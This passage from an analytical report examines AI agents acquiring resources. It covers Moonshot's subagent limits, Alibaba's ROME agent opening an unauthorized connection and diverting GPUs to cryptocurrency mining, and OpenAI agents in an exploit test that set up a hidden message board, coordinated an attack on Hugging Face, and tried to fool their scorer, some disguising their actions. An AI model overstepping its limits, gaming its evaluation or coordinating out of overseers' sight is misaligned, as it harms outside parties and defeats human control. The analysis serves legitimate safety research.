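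These figures are ceilings, and Moonshot does not publish how many subagents a typical task uses. The limits also leave little room for each subagent. If a task used all 300 and all 4,000 steps, each subagent would average about 13 steps, even if the orchestrator took none. (Elsewhere on the page, Moonshot gives the figure as "over 4,000 tool calls", so it may not be an exact cap.)

In one of Moonshot's showcase tasks, the orchestrator did spawn 300 subagents. The user had asked for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, so there were as many subagents as entries in the finished table. In another showcase, 20 subagents rewrote a novel in 20 literary styles. In both, the orchestrator seems to have counted the parts of the task and spawned accordingly. This is a sensible way to divide work, but it doesn't show that the tasks needed that many subagents. A single subagent might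 be able to name a niche's top three creators by reading one ranking, which three subagents would each have to read.

Moonshot warns that these tasks use significantly more credits than standard agent tasks. If 300 subagents worked throughout a run and finished about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, as advertised, they would do about 67 times as much work as that agent. Actual runs probably keep far fewer subagents busy at once, and Moonshot does not say that the speed figure comes from a run with 300. In the K2.5 version, heavy spawning could also be a lasting effect of the bonus for spawning subagents during training.

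### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

An orchestrator that wastes subagents still stays within the limits set by its user or developer. ROME, a model that a team at Alibaba trained to do programming and other multi-step computer tasks, exceeded such limits. Its framework lets a main agent hand parts of a task to subagents, though the team's account of the incident mentions only one agent.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent in training opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. These were the most serious of a series of policy violations, which the team first noticed when a firewall reported a burst of them from the training servers. The team initially suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at times when the agent was calling tools and running code.

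The prompts did not ask for mining, and the tasks did not require it. The ROME team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of tool use under reinforcement learning. Because money is useful for almost any goal, this appears to be the kind of acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and it is more striking than an agent taking 500 credits because its task is 500 credits short.

But mining uses up computing power to earn money, which helps an agent only if it can later spend that money. Knowing who controlled the account that received the proceeds would therefore be the most informative detail. Resource seeking would be a strong explanation if the agent had created the account and kept the means to use it, but an agent that had copied an account number from a public example could never have spent the proceeds. The ROME team does not report whether the mining earned anything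 or where any proceeds went.

Undirected exploration could also explain the mining. During reinforcement learning, an agent tries many commands, and public code includes plenty of mining software, so an agent with access to idle processors might run a familiar sequence of commands without planning the result. The agent might also have run someone else's malicious code. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and later built safety tests around repositories containing malicious files. The team observed the agent starting the tool calls that led to the violations, which makes an outside attack unlikely but doesn't entirely rule out a hidden program in the code it ran.

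It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning on task success caused the mining. Before that stage, ROME was trained on a large collection of other models' work, and the team does not report testing that earlier version for the same violations. Mining that didn't help with the task would not raise a reward based on success, although it might be reinforced by accident if it happened during a successful rollout. If training had steadily reinforced mining, it should have become more common, but the team reports that the violations followed no clear pattern over time. This is only weak evidence against training as the cause, because the report covers all the violations and not mining in particular.

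It is also impossible to work out how often ROME did this. The team analysed its logs and sorted the problems into categories, but did not report how many mining episodes or rollouts there were. The rate matters because five episodes in a thousand rollouts would suggest a tendency, while five in ten million could be rare accidents of exploration.

### The attack on Hugging Face

There is much more evidence about the motives of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt analysed them for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

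The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a given weakness in software and retrieve a "flag" as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be exploited. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered other agents, and set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

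Within hours, the agents could produce the correct flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it, which led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were guarding against. If so, the flag alone would have earned a passing score, and the days of further work were unnecessary. The agents could not confirm this, so they seem to have done an enormous amount of extra work as a precaution. This illustrates how an agent that is unsure about its reward can use far more resources than it needs to earn that reward.

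#### An orchestrator with borrowed agents

One agent became an orchestrator without anyone giving it subagents. It named itself PHASEONE[big] and divided the work among hundreds of other agents, each of which already had its own task. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. (With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.)

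PHASEONE[big] also complained of duplicated effort, and the agents developed rules for claiming, holding and stopping work. A group trying to use its members efficiently would do this, as Omohundro's efficiency drive predicts when a resource is scarce. The scarce resource here was the time of other agents that OpenAI had assigned to different tasks.

The instrumental reading has some merit, because recruiting helpers and gaining access to outside systems are useful for many goals. But the convergence was less surprising than it may appear. Although the agents had different software to attack, they all needed a pass from the same scorer. A general way to fool that scorer would have helped every agent whose task was impossible, whether or not any of them valued helpers or access for later use.

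Reward hacking, getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, explains the choice of target better. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes a universal cheat that the agents developed within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept. This reading is compatible with instrumental behaviour, since the agents took other agents' time and outside access in order to pass. Judging by the evidence about their motive, they used these resources for the present task, so this is not clearly a case of resource seeking.

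Some agents ran experiments to produce information for the group, even though the experiments could have made them fail their own tasks. This is odd for an agent that cares only about its own score, but some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag too early, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

#### How far the numbers go

The incident is closer to one large event than to 700 independent signs of a tendency. The 700 agents shared a message board, read one another's plans and received assignments, so a few early decisions could have drawn in hundreds of others. Their assigned task also required breaking into software, so the incident is an unreliable guide to how an orchestrator that writes research reports would behave.

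OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the main board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes an agent that recognized the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. But agents that never found the board had no chance to refuse, so their absence doesn't show restraint.

The investigators' interpretation of the motive also has limits, partly because they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small-scale actions that the agents under study had successfully disguised. An agent's written reasoning may also omit some influences on its behaviour. Still, the agents under study discussed the scorer at length in many transcripts, which makes a hidden interest in collecting resources a more complicated explanation.

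The role of training is harder to judge. OpenAI described one of the models, an internal one, as highly persistent, and rewarding success could plausibly teach a model to keep trying after permitted methods fail. Impossible tasks would then make the problem more likely, much as blocked procedures raised the rate of forbidden shortcuts in the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. But the investigators did not cover earlier incidents during training or compare versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning.

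### Observations that would separate the explanations

The table shows what we would expect under each reading. We inferred the entries from the definitions, and an agent could fit more than one column.

| Observation | Resource seeking | Undirected exploration | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows that it has passed | Keeps its access, helpers or money | May continue or stop for no clear reason | Stops |
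| Permitted methods are enough to pass | Still takes resources if they could be useful later | Still takes some occasionally | Takes resources only if cheating is easier |
| The resource cannot affect the score | Takes it if it will last | Takes it occasionally | Ignores it |
| The agent obtains money | Keeps control of the account | May send it to an account it cannot use | Uses it only to improve its score |

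ROME's mining fits exploration or resource seeking better than reward hacking, because the tasks did not require mining. The Hugging Face attack fits reward hacking best, because the agents repeatedly targeted the scorer. Random exploration may explain how the first agent came across the other agents, but not days of organised work.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for independent investigations of the attack's root causes, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI could test this by giving saved versions of the same model impossible tasks in a fully simulated network. In some of those tasks, OpenAI should notify the agent as soon as it has passed. If the agent kept recruiting helpers after that, it would be much harder to explain its behaviour as only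 an attempt to satisfy the scorer.
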